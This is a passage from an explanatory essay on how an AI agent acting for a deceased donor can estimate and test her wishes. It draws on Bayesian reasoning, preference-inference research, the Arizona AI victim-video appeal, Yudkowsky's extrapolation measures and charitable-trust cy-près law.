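The agent then finds two pieces of personal evidence. An old neighbour remembers Marta defending the Novaks when they left the village to farm in another district. The agent judges that someone who would move the fund is twice as likely to have done this as someone who wouldn't, so the memory favours moving it by 2 to 1. In a letter, Marta also tells her sister that she would rather see the cooperative buy land over the hill than watch another family stop farming. The agent thinks the letter favours moving it by 3 to 1.

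*Bayes' theorem*, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, allows the agent to multiply the odds by the strength of each piece:

odds of moving = 2/3 × 2 × 3 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 4/5, or 80%.

The multiplication assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know what Marta would choose, one doesn't make the other more likely. The agent checks the dates and finds that both come from the same quarrel. The chairman of the cooperative called the Novaks deserters at a meeting, Marta defended them, and she wrote to her sister that night. Perhaps she was expressing a settled view about farming, but she may also have been furious with the chairman.

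If the agent counts only the letter, the stronger piece of evidence, the odds are 2/3 × 3 = 2, and the probability falls to 67%. The neighbour's memory might still add a little, since it confirms that Marta said in public what she wrote in private. If it multiplied the odds by 1.3, the probability would be about 72%.

An AI twin's prediction of a move should not count as a third piece of evidence if the twin has read the letter. Neither should an account from the grandson's aunt, if she knows about the quarrel only because the sister showed her the letter. Counting either would make the case look stronger without adding any evidence.

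The base rate matters as much as the letters:

| Base rate for moving | Letter only | Letter and memory, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 60% |
| 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 60% | 82% | 90% |

An agent that isn't sure whether to compare Marta with farmers or with founders of village charities could therefore get anything from 43% to 82% from the same letter. How strongly the letter favours moving is also a judgment. With a base rate of 40%, the probability is 50% if the letter favours moving by 1.5 to 1, and 77% if by 5 to 1. The agent should report this range along with the 67%, so that nobody mistakes the 67% for a measurement.

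The agent should also look just as hard for evidence on the other side. Suppose an account book shows that Marta once turned down excellent land in the next district at half its price, and the agent judges that this counts against moving by 3 to 1. This evidence would exactly cancel the letter and return the estimate to the base rate of 40%. If the agent had stopped searching once it found the letter, it would have gone to court with an estimate of 67%.

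Even if the figure is 67%, the agent has to divide the remaining third among the grandson's wetland, draining the fields and closing the fund, using evidence that bears on each.

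## Test whether the answer comes from the person

The agent can reason correctly from its evidence to a 67% chance that Marta would move the fund, even if that evidence has very little to do with her. The neighbour may have remembered what he would have done in her place, or an AI system may have given the answer it gives about most elderly landowners. The agent needs to find out how much its answer depends on Marta.

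The minutes of Marta's last cooperative meeting will show whether a prediction of her vote is right. No record can show what she would want if she were wiser or had lived to 100, because neither happened. The agent can partly check a prediction of what she would want after a day with a good adviser. Marta never read the groundwater report, but she got other bad news, such as a failed well or a collapse in the price of milk, and the agent can test whether its method would have predicted what she did next.

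The agent can predict Marta's vote from patterns in her behaviour alone, but to work out what she would want if she were wiser, it also has to decide which of her choices expressed her values and which were mistakes.

### The same acts fit many sets of values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't show which choices were mistakes. The paper is about AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them.

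Their model of a person has three parts. The *policy*, π, is what she does in every possible situation. The *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a score from −1 to 1, according to how much she values it. The *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all her good sense, biases and bad habits. A planner and a reward function explain her behaviour if together they produce it:

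p(R) = π

The agent can observe π and has to infer R. But any reward function is compatible with π, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always output π. So whatever Marta valued, a strange enough way of making decisions would have led her to do exactly what she did.

Suppose she really did sell a good field in another district to keep a wet one beside the churchyard. Each row of this table explains the sale:

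| What Marta valued | How she chose |
|---|---|
| The land beside the churchyard | Sensibly, with ordinary mistakes |
| Nothing | By fixed habit, whatever she valued |
| Doing exactly what she did | By taking whichever action scored highest at that moment |
| Getting away from the churchyard | By always taking the action that served her values worst |

These explanations would lead the agent to do very different things. If Marta valued nothing, she had no wishes for the agent to serve. If everything she did matched her values, she never made a mistake, so learning about the salt wouldn't correct anything. If she always acted against her values, the agent should undo everything she worked for.

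More evidence wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it would learn nothing from another box of letters. Marta's statements have the same problem, because writing "I love this village" is also something she did, and a sufficiently perverse planner would make her write it if she hated the place.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the agent does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function. The agent can't exclude that reward function, because behaviour doesn't rule any out.

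### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. By that measure, the first row of the table is probably not the simplest, though it may seem to be.

Any explanation of Marta's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The explanation from habit is barely longer than that minimum, because it lists what she did and sets every value to zero. The explanation in the first row has to list what she loved and describe how far she fell short of pursuing it. In an experiment on *anchoring*, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong this bias was and why it seemed stronger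 for chocolate than for wine.

The explanation with opposite values is about as short as the sensible one. If a planner p produces behaviour π from scores R, then a planner that reverses its scores before applying p produces the same behaviour from −R. The program needs only two extra minus signs. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish a woman who loved her village from one who hated it and always chose badly.

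Program length varies with the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. For these results, Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one that can reverse a sign or look up a maximum in a few steps. They conjecture that sensible explanations are longer and support this with examples such as anchoring, but they don't prove it. The argument about opposite values doesn't need the conjecture.

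### Assumptions that come from somewhere else

In practice, nobody in the village thinks that Marta secretly hated it. People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes others make, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that didn't come from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* because some are beliefs about what counts as roughly rational.

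The agent might assume that Marta had ordinary human attachments, that she usually acted in ways she believed would achieve her aims, and that she generally meant what she wrote to people she trusted. Most people would accept these assumptions without discussion. With them, the agent can reject the last three rows of the table.

Others are harder to agree on. On the night she quarrelled with the cooperative's chairman, Marta wrote to her sister about buying land over the hill. If anger made her exaggerate, the agent should give the letter little weight, and its estimate stays near the base rate of 40%. If anger made her say what she usually kept quiet, the agent should give the letter full weight, and its estimate rises to 67%. To choose between these readings, the agent has to assume something about how anger affects what people say.

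Armstrong and Mindermann also give evidence that such assumptions vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In an experiment on a famous gambling puzzle, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can change what people report about their own values. So when someone separates Marta's values from her mistakes, the result also reflects their own culture, temperament and recent history.

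It therefore matters who makes the assumptions. Marta could have made some herself, for instance by writing "ignore anything I said in a temper". Courts make others, as Megarry did when he decided that an imaginary patient should disregard dislikes that were "beyond reason". When neither has made the assumptions needed, the agent has to make them. It should write them down before it knows which option they favour, and it shouldn't let anyone who would profit from an option choose them.

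### Projection

*Projection* means attributing one's own wishes to the person one is deciding for. In 2001, Angela Fagerlin and colleagues asked people to predict whether someone close to them would want life-sustaining treatment, and to say whether they would want it themselves. Their predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the other person's.

Projection can be hard to notice because it often gives the right answer. Suppose a neighbour would have agreed with Marta on seven farming questions out of ten. If he answers all ten by imagining what he would do, he gets 70% right. Surrogates in medical studies are about as accurate, so his score doesn't reveal that he never thought about her. His projection shows only on the three questions where they would have disagreed, all of which he gets wrong.

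Someone who knows little about Marta but lived a similar life may predict her wishes better by projecting his own than by guessing. Projection becomes dangerous when the predictor differs from her on the point at issue. Her grandson grew up after the salt arrived and works on wetlands, so his preferences are a poor guide to those of a woman who ran a farming cooperative.

A language model makes much the same mistake when it presents patterns learned from other people as Marta's own views.

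### Interest

The grandson would also profit from the wetland, which may skew his account even if he is honest. He may remember his grandmother admiring herons and have forgotten the afternoon she complained about them. If he keeps the family papers, he may hand over only the letters that seem important to him, and the agent will never know what the rest contained.

Someone with a stake in the decision can also choose among answers. Suppose an AI twin of Marta recommends the wetland in one run out of five, and her grandson wants that answer. If he runs the twin ten times, he has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting it at least once, and he can submit only that result. Even if the output is genuine, it would mislead the agent. The agent should ask for every run or do the runs itself.

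### A dead man addresses the court

An Arizona court case shows how an inference about a dead person can start to look like that person's testimony. In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, after a confrontation between drivers at a red light. A jury later convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter.

Arizona allows victims and their families to address the judge before sentencing. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, couldn't find the words for her own statement, but she kept hearing in her head what her brother would say (Michigan Public, 2025). She used AI to make a video of him saying it. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that Wales wrote all the words and the AI supplied his likeness and voice.

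Her main evidence was that she knew him. The Copper Courier describes the script as reflecting Pelkey's forgiving character. Prosecutors later argued that the script was also consistent with something he had written, which his brother read in court.

At the hearing in May 2025, ten people spoke in support of Pelkey, and the video came last. WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot* quotes the video's opening, where the figure says it is a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". The figure later tells Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and that it believes in forgiveness. It also claims to be "a true representation" of who Pelkey was.

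Judge Todd Lang said, "I loved that AI." He thought the forgiveness was genuine and reflected the character he had heard about that day. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), this was the longest term available, and prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

Lang seems to have thought the video was accurate partly because it matched the day's other statements. But those statements came from Pelkey's relatives and friends, and his sister wrote the video's script. The match shows that people close to Pelkey described him in similar ways. It adds little evidence that he would have forgiven the man who killed him.

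Horcasitas appealed. The state and the family replied that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was like any other video shown at such hearings, as Mealey's reported in *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The state also called the video reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things.

On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. It compared the AI video with photographs from an earlier case that showed a murdered police officer's children at his graveside. Those photographs came close to prejudicing the judge, but they recorded a real event, whereas the video showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". The court objected that the video removed the "interpretive distance" between the family's belief about Pelkey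 and his own voice. It held that no disclaimer could fix this, though the family could show the real footage of Pelkey in the video.

The ruling may not be final. KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors were appealing to the state's Supreme Court by 30 October 2026.

Pelkey might have forgiven Horcasitas, but the court didn't need to decide that, because it was deciding whether the sentencing was fair to Horcasitas. Wales didn't simply give her brother the family's own feelings, since Lang remarked on how angry they were. But Wales told Gault that she wanted the video to sway the judge. A script can be both sincere and strategic, and a viewer can't tell how much of it came from Pelkey.

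If there is another hearing, Wales is prepared to read the same lines herself. Her inference would be the same, but the judge would hear it as hers and could ask what it was based on. Marta's agent should likewise require the grandson to present his inference as his own. He can argue that his grandmother would have wanted a wetland, but he shouldn't bring a film of her asking for one. The agent should also write "we infer that Marta would have moved the fund" rather than put the sentence in her voice.

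### Take her record away

The agent can test its own inference more directly. Of the six checks below, two adapt methods that researchers use to evaluate prediction systems. The other four, which use strangers' records, blinded estimators, citations and opposite arguments, are proposals. None of the six is established practice among agents who act for the dead.

The simplest check is to ask the same question without Marta's personal record. The method still gets the facts about the salt, the land for sale and the four families, but no letters, account books or memories. If it gives moving the fund a probability of 67% with her record and 66% without it, the agent has learned almost nothing from the record.

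This check keeps researchers from giving a model credit for answers it would have produced without any information about the person. Jia et al. and Di Cursi et al. both included runs without personal information, and the personality study also compared its results with answers drawn at random from the general population's scores. Both studies tested many living people whose real answers were known. Marta's real answer isn't known, so the check can show whether the record changed the estimate but not whether it made the estimate more accurate.

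An unchanged answer isn't necessarily wrong. Nearly everyone would refuse to turn the village fields into a casino, and Marta's letters may only confirm that she was like everyone else. But the agent should then say that comparable people would refuse and that it found no reason to think Marta was different, which is a weaker claim than "Marta would refuse".

Removing Marta's whole record at once can also hide evidence that cancels out, so the agent should remove one item at a time. The estimate rises from 40% to 67% without the account book and falls from 40% to about 18% without the letter to her sister, so her record does matter here, but these two items push the estimate in opposite directions.

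If the estimator is a person, he can't forget a letter he has read. Somebody else has to make the estimate without it.

### Give the method a stranger's record

A method's answer may depend on whether it is given a personal record, but not on what the record says. For example, a language model might give a more sentimental answer about any village once its input includes an old woman's letters. Removing Marta's letters would then change the answer, so the answer would appear to reflect something about her.

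The agent can detect this by swapping in other people's records. It collects the papers of 20 people who also cared about a village and its farms, changes the names to fit, and asks the finished question about each. If the method recommends moving the fund for 16 of the 20, the same answer for Marta is weak evidence about her, because the method gives it for nearly anyone. If it recommended moving the fund for only 3, its answer for Marta would depend much more on her record.

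A sample of 20 strangers gives only a rough estimate. If 16 of them get the same answer, the true share among such people could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. The agent learns more by comparing probabilities than by counting recommendations. The method might recommend moving for both Marta and 16 of the strangers, but with a probability of 90% for her and around 60% for them. If her record were just like the strangers' records, her probability would be higher than all 20 of theirs by chance only once in 21 times.

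The strangers should match Marta on every trait the base rate already includes, so that any remaining difference comes from her own papers. If the agent uses records from city bankers, Marta will look distinctive merely because she was a farmer.

Research on digital personas gives some reason to expect failures on this check. Jia and colleagues grouped real respondents by their answers, then grouped the same people's personas by the personas' answers. They compared the two groupings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. On the panel's regular questions, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and personal information scored 0.011 or less, and the other scored 0.133. So a persona can get many individual answers right without reproducing the combination of answers that distinguishes someone from other people.

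### Hide her last ten years

The agent can also test its method on choices that Marta really made. It uses only her papers up to the age of 60 to predict 25 choices that she documented between 60 and 70. Jia and colleagues tested their digital personas in the same way.

Suppose the method gets 17 of the 25 choices right, and the agent gets 15 right using base rates, by always predicting what most comparable people would do. The difference is well within chance, so it doesn't show that the method's answers come from knowledge of Marta. A method with the same 60% accuracy as the base rates would get 17 or more right in about 27% of such tests. It would get 20 or more right in only about 3%, so luck would be an unlikely explanation for a score of 20.

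A better comparison uses only the choices where the two predictions disagree. If the method was right and the base rates wrong on five of these choices, and the reverse was true on three, coin tosses would favor the method on at least five of the eight about 36% of the time. This comparison wouldn't show that the method's predictions reflected anything specific to Marta either.

Twenty-five choices are too few to detect a modest advantage, so the result also doesn't show that the method is useless. If the method's real accuracy were 68%, the agent would need more than 200 choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 60%. A survey panel can supply that many answers, but most people leave far fewer important choices on record.

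Knowledge of Marta's last ten years can spoil the test. A neighbour who knew her until she died can't forget them, and an AI system may have read her obituary. The agent could also spoil it by picking the 25 choices after seeing which ones the method gets right, so it should list them beforehand. Routine choices, such as ordering the same seed each spring, make every method look good and are weak evidence about the fund. The most useful choices are those where Marta had to give up one thing she cared about for another, or had just learned that a plan wouldn't work. If the method predicts how she reacted to a failed well, that gives some support to its answer about the salt.

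The method would clearly fail if it scored at or below the base rates over many choices. This could be because it never modelled Marta accurately, or because she changed in her sixties. If the errors are scattered, the first is more likely. If nearly all of them are predictions that she would put the village first, when she had started to put farming first, she probably changed, and the agent should rely more on her later papers.

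### Keep estimators apart and uninformed about who gains

The agent can give several people the same file and ask each of them to estimate Marta's choice. The file should contain the four options and the evidence, but not who supports each option or who would be paid. Each person writes down a probability for every option before talking to the others.

Hiding who gains also protects the grandson. People who know that his firm would profit may be so suspicious that they dismiss good evidence for the wetland. If three estimators who know this put the wetland's probability at about 10% and three who don't put it at about 30%, the difference may come from their opinion of the grandson. With only six people, it may also be chance, so the agent should find out which passages the two groups read differently.

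The same exercise can reveal projection. After giving an estimate, each person writes down what they would do with the land themselves. Suppose those who personally prefer the wetland estimate a 60% chance that Marta would have chosen it, while the others estimate 20%. They all read the same file, so the difference must come from the readers. The estimates also fail the test if they vary widely with no pattern, such as 25%, 50% and 85% for moving the fund, because averaging them would hide how little can be inferred from the file.

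Agreement between estimators is less informative than disagreement. People from the same village may share assumptions about what a sensible woman would want, and all be wrong about Marta for the same reason. The problem is worse with AI systems, since asking a hundred copies of one model is more like asking a single estimator a hundred times. The agent should use different models and include people with other backgrounds.

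### Ask for a passage or an act at each step

An extrapolation usually has several steps, and a confident summary can hide the step where the evidence ends. The agent can list the steps and cite a source for each.

Someone arguing for moving the fund might first claim that Marta valued farming above keeping it in the village, citing the letter about land over the hill. They might then claim that she accepted that families sometimes had to leave, citing her defence of the Novaks. The last step, that she would have accepted land twenty miles away, has no direct source. The land over the hill may have been within walking distance.

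The grandson could start with a postcard in which she admired some herons, then claim that thirty more years would have deepened this interest and that she would eventually have put birds before farms. He could not support either claim with anything she said or did, because the postcard is his only evidence and it shows just that she once liked some herons.

An argument fails this check if an important step has no source, or if the source doesn't support the step. Somebody has to read each source, because language models can invent quotations and people can misremember them. An agent would check the Pelkey script line by line. Years of churchgoing might support a line about believing in God, but the line about friendship with the man who shot him needs its own source.

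Some steps can never have a source of this kind. No letter can prove that Marta's anger distorted her judgment, because anything she said about her temper would also need interpreting. The agent should label these steps as assumptions and record who made them. If the list of assumptions is long, the answer may not come from the person, even if each assumption sounds reasonable.

### Write the strongest opposite case

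The last check is to ask someone to write the best argument for the opposite answer, using the same record. If the agent thinks Marta would have moved the fund, this writer argues that she would have kept the money in the village.

She might start with the sale of the good field to save the wet one beside the churchyard. The account book shows Marta refusing excellent land in the next district at half its price. Marta wrote the letter about land over the hill on a single night when she was furious, and she never proposed the purchase when she was calm. Even Marta's defence of the Novaks fits, since she could defend their right to leave and still want everyone else to stay.

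The opposing argument is strong and may use fewer unsupported steps than the original. The agent can give both arguments to a reader who doesn't know which one the agent prefers. If the reader can't tell which is better supported, the record doesn't settle the question.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result guarantees that an opposite argument exists for any record, so finding one is not a failure. A determined writer could argue that Marta hated farming and spent fifty years at it through weakness of will. Comparing the two arguments is useful only if both give a source for each step and label each assumption. Then the reader can see that the argument that she hated farming needs one strange assumption after another. But a short list of assumptions can contain an absurd one, so the reader can't just count them and still has to use ordinary judgment about people, which Armstrong and Mindermann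 think nobody can avoid.

### Where testing stops

Hiding Marta's last ten years from a method tests only how well it predicts the choices she made while alive, including how she reacted to news and how she changed between 60 and 70. The test can't show that she was wiser at 70 than at 60, and it doesn't cover the thirty years after her death.

The remaining checks can also be applied to a wiser or older Marta, but they can only show that an answer was invented. If the agent asks what each of the 20 strangers would want after thirty more years of life, and the method predicts that 18 of them would become conservationists, it is applying a standard story about how people mature. The grandson then can't present its answer as a discovery about his grandmother. The list of sources can also show that a claim about Marta at 100 rests on one postcard, and blinded estimators can show that the claim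 appeals mainly to people who like wetlands.

If a claim about a wiser Marta passes all these tests, the agent knows that the claim depends on her record, that several people reached it without knowing who would gain, and that the opposite argument was weaker. The claim could still be false. Suppose the hidden years show that Marta nearly always carried out threats she made in a temper. The agent can now predict her better, and it may reasonably treat the angry letter as stronger evidence of what she would have done. But it can't tell whether her temper showed what she cared about or regularly made her act against it, and a wiser Marta would act differently in the two cases.

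## Act on the estimate, wait, or hand the decision over

An estimate can pass every test and still be wrong, so Marta's agent has to decide how sure it must be before it spends her money. If it isn't sure enough, it can keep the fund's options open while it looks for more evidence, or pass the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky described three measures of how an extrapolated wish can be a poor guide to action. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

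*Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is. There is no spread if you will predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one, but there is some if the chance that you will want one is 30%. Spread can come from real randomness, an unknown fact, or a calculation too long to finish. Much of the spread in Marta's case comes from unknown facts, such as what she told her sister on calmer days, and the agent can reduce it by looking for those facts.

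Imagining a better version of someone can reduce or increase spread. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a person can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But if they are unsure what kind of person they want to be, that one doubt may make hundreds of their other decisions unpredictable.

*Muddle* is how much the wish contradicts itself. For example, if you wouldn't want a banana once you got one but would complain indignantly if you didn't get one, more information about you won't help anyone trying to please you. Fred's wish about the boxes is also muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond may be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty.

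A choice can be painful without being muddled. Marta might have chosen to move the farms and still grieved for the village. Her wish would be muddled if she would have wanted the farms back as soon as they left, and wanted them gone as soon as they returned.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the actual person, and how firm the steps leading to it are. Yudkowsky calls the person's actual decision "ground zero". At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the answer seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

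Buying land twenty miles away because of the salt is a short distance from Marta's instruction. A wetland she would favour only after years among ecologists is at least a medium distance from it. Probability doesn't measure this distance, because the agent might be more confident of a wish that would have baffled her (90%) than of one she would have understood at once (67%).

### Why a prohibition needs less evidence

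Yudkowsky thinks distance and spread should weaken "do this" much faster than they weaken "don't do that". He supposes that our unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% chance of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may not be a good reason to encourage people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they already have.

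If the extrapolation is wrong, obeying an instruction usually does more damage than obeying a prohibition, because an instruction rules out nearly every outcome but one, while a prohibition usually rules out only a few.

Suppose Marta's agent has to sell one field to pay for drainage. It estimates a 30% chance that she would have minded losing the wet field beside the churchyard more than any other. That is a good reason to sell a different field if the price is similar, though it would be a poor reason to buy more land beside the churchyard.

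People can disguise instructions as prohibitions. For example, "buy land elsewhere" can become "don't let the farming stop", which rules out both the wetland and closing the fund. If a supposed prohibition leaves only one or two options, the agent should therefore require about as much evidence for it as for an instruction.

When spread and muddle are too high, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the problem pending and either calls a programmer, suspends itself, or carries out a controlled shutdown. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the attempt to fail "visibly and safely".

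### Whether these rules suit Marta's agent

Yudkowsky wrote these rules for a superintelligence acting on behalf of everyone alive, whose mistakes could be permanent and affect the whole species. Marta's agent can at worst waste one fund and harm one village, which is a reason to let it act on less certainty than the superintelligence would need.

In his proposal, the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates also live with the results. Acting on Marta's wishes affects the four families and the other villagers, but can no longer affect her. If the agent follows a "don't" from her, a family may lose its farm. The families also have interests of their own, which the agent shouldn't treat merely as evidence about what she wanted. If all four refuse to move twenty miles, the agent has a good reason not to buy the land for them, whatever it has inferred about Marta.

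Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open until people make the choices that humanity's future depends on. Marta can't make any more choices, so her agent gains from waiting only if better evidence or better options may appear. In the meantime, the salt spreads and families may leave.

The rule against guessing suits Marta's agent well, with some changes. An AI system that runs the fund should stop and explain what it can't determine. It should call the trustee, who can go to court, rather than its programmers, who have no authority over Marta's money. Somebody still has to hold the money and look after the fields, so the agent can't just shut down. It needs a temporary arrangement that does little harm.

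Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky demoted his rules on how strongly an extrapolated wish should influence events, including the difference between "do" and "don't", to possible features of a good future that people might or might not choose. He worried that the rules could make it too hard for humanity to improve on the programmers' first design. That worry doesn't apply to Marta, who can't improve on anything her agent designs. Making it hard to depart from her instruction is one of the few ways left to protect her.

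### How sure the agent has to be

As a temporary arrangement, the agent could rent the salted fields, one year at a time, to families with sheep, which can graze on salt-tolerant plants. This lease helps both farming and the village a little, and the agent can end it.

Suppose moving the fund scores 1 if Marta would have chosen it and −2 if she wouldn't, and the lease scores 0.2 either way. All these values are invented. A mistaken move scores so badly because the agent would have sold the village's land and may never get it back. If p is the probability that Marta would have moved the fund, the expected score of moving it is:

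p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

Moving beats the lease when 3p − 2 is greater than 0.2, so p has to be above about 73%. Moving has an expected score of 0.4 at the 80% estimate and about 0 at the 67% estimate. Since the 80% came from counting two pieces of evidence from the same quarrel as if they were independent, the agent should choose the lease for now. The 72% it reached by giving the neighbour's memory a little weight is also slightly too low to justify moving.

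The threshold depends heavily on the assumed scores:

| Score if the move is wrong | Score of the lease | Probability needed to move |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2 | 60% |
| −2 | 0.2 | 73% |
| −4 | 0.2 | 84% |
| −2 | −0.1 | 63% |

In the last row, the lease does harm, perhaps because families are giving up and leaving while the agent waits, so the 67% estimate is high enough to act on. An agent that sets these scores after seeing the probability can justify almost anything, so it should write them down first and give its reasons. Some reasons should come from Marta's record, such as how she felt about selling land, and others from the families.

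Muddle raises the threshold even if the probability stays the same. If Marta would have chosen the move but regretted it half the time, a correct move might score only 0.6. The agent would then need to be about 85% sure, so the 80% estimate would not be enough.

Distance is harder to include in this calculation. If the agent is 80% sure of a wish, the calculation gives it the same weight whether Marta would have recognised it in an afternoon or understood it only after decades of change. The agent should therefore first exclude options that are too distant and apply the threshold only to the rest. Otherwise it could act on a forecast of what Marta would have wanted at 100 just because the forecast is probably right, although she gave nobody permission to act on it.

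Waiting is worth more if the agent could learn something that would change the decision. Suppose a search of the cooperative's archive would take a year and is equally likely to raise the 67% to 87% or lower it to 47%. At 87% the agent would move, which scores 0.61, and at 47% the agent would keep the lease, which scores 0.2. The average is about 0.4, twice the score for keeping the lease without a search. If the search could only change the estimate to 72% or 62%, the agent would keep the lease either way, and the search would waste money.

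The agent may also be able to make the move reversible. Renting the land twenty miles away for a few seasons might score 0.7 if the estimate is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. At 67%, renting has an expected score of about 0.3, which is higher than the lease, and even at 80% it scores slightly more than buying. With these numbers, buying is the best choice only above about 83%. The agent should therefore find out whether it can rent before deciding whether 67% is enough.

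### What the law tries first

The trustee may have no legal power to move the fund, however sure the agent is. The law then provides fallbacks, usually starting with Marta's deed. If the deed names another use for the money, the trustee normally follows it. If it doesn't, a court may change how the trustee runs the fund. Changing the fund's purpose is a later fallback, and for charitable gifts it requires the doctrine of cy-près.

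The name "cy-près" comes from an Old French phrase meaning "as near as possible", but the idea is older. Ryan (2023), in *An Historical and Empirical Analysis of the Cy-près Doctrine*, retells a Roman case in which a man left a city money for yearly games in his memory, but the games were illegal. The jurist Modestinus thought it unjust to give the money back to the heirs, so he told the heirs and the city's leading citizens to find a lawful way to preserve the man's memory.

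England later had two versions of cy-près. Courts used judicial cy-près to carry out the donor's charitable intention, while the Crown used prerogative cy-près at its own discretion, whatever the donor had intended. According to Ryan, confusion between the two may be one reason early American courts rejected the doctrine. Marta's agent is similarly tempted to present its own discretion as her intention.

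Under the traditional American rule, quoted in Dale's *The Buck Trust* (1987), a court may choose another purpose for a gift only if the donor's particular purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal and the donor also had a more general intention to give to charity. The new purpose must fall within that general intention. In California, *Estate of Puckett* cites an earlier ruling that the impossibility or impracticality must be permanent. If rain would wash the salt out of Marta's fields in five years, her agent would have trouble meeting that test.

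Because a general intention is required, courts must decide how broadly to read a gift, and they can disagree about the same record. The painter Georgia O'Keeffe gave Fisk University in Nashville 101 artworks on condition that it display them together and never sell them. When the university ran short of money, a trial court found that she intended only that arrangement. An appeal court found that she wanted to promote the study of art in Nashville and the South.

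Under the traditional rule, a charitable trust fails if the donor had no general charitable intention, and the money may go back to the heirs. Marta's grandson could gain by arguing that she cared only about the village fields.

The Uniform Trust Code, a model law from 2000 that many American states have adopted, largely removes that argument. Under the Code, courts presume a general charitable intention, because most donors would prefer another charitable use to letting the gift fail. The Code also adds "wasteful" to the reasons for applying cy-près. If Marta's fund counts as charitable, the failure of the fields won't return the money to her family.

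Under a separate section of the Code, a court may change the terms of a private or charitable trust because of circumstances its maker didn't anticipate, if the change will further the trust's purposes. As far as practicable, the change must follow the maker's "probable intention". The Maine Legislature's *Modification or termination because of unanticipated circumstances* uses the same words. According to the official comments, the unanticipated circumstances may already have existed when the maker created the trust, so it wouldn't matter if salt was already moving under Marta's fields when she signed.

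California's test is stricter. Under Probate Code section 15409, a court can change the trust only if keeping to its existing terms would "defeat or substantially impair" its purposes. If the salt had cut the village's harvests by a tenth, moving the fund might further Marta's purpose, but it would be hard to argue that leaving it in place would defeat that purpose. If most crops fail, the case probably meets both tests.

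None of this law depends on what Marta would have come to value by 100. Brody (2004) explains that courts applying cy-près traditionally look for what the donor would have wanted if she had known of the new circumstance when she made the gift. That is the version of the hypothetical in which Marta receives a forecast of the salt before she dies.

It is harder to say how often courts agree to such changes. Ryan studied published American cases up to 2019 and found that courts became more willing to apply cy-près over time. They were less willing where private interests were involved, or where the money would go back to the donor's side or to someone else if the gift failed. Published cases leave out settled disputes and unopposed requests, so the study can't show how likely a court is to grant an ordinary request that nobody contests.

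### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left most of her estate for charitable purposes in Marin County, California. Her main asset was oil company stock, which the tax authorities valued at about $170 a share. In 1979 Shell bought the stock at $3,665 a share, and the trust received about $253 million. Dale describes Marin as the second-wealthiest county in the United States.

The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the Buck Trust's money, also served four other counties. Its *variance power* let it change a donor's purpose without going to court, but only if the distribution committee voted unanimously. In January 1984, four members voted to relax the rule that the money be spent in Marin, two voted against and one abstained. The foundation then asked a court to let it spend some of the income in the other counties on the basis of need, according to its report *The Unique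 Challenge of the Buck Trust*.

The foundation argued that restricting the money to Marin had become "impracticable" because the trust was now so large, Marin was so rich and its neighbours needed the money more. It didn't claim that spending the money in Marin was impossible or illegal, or that the county had no charitable needs left. Judge Homer Thompson excluded evidence comparing needs in different counties. The foundation gave up in July 1986, after nearly six months of trial, but other parties kept pressing the request. On 15 August, Thompson refused to apply cy-près.

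The law professor John Simon had supported the foundation by extrapolating what Buck would have wanted. Most foundations give over a wider area when they have more money, and Buck's original gift fitted that pattern. Simon asked whether she would have wanted to become the one exception when her gift turned out to be far larger than she expected. This is an argument from a base rate, in the terms used for Marta's case.

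The personal evidence favoured Marin. Buck had signed five wills between 1961 and 1973, and each limited the money to the county. Her lawyer and neighbour, John Cook, insisted that she would have kept the limit however large the fund became. He said she and her husband had thought the shares were worth much more than their market price and had told him to hold them. Cook had drafted the will and was a trustee, so he had a stake in the outcome, but the wills don't depend on his memory. Thompson found that Buck meant the trust to serve Marin whatever its value.

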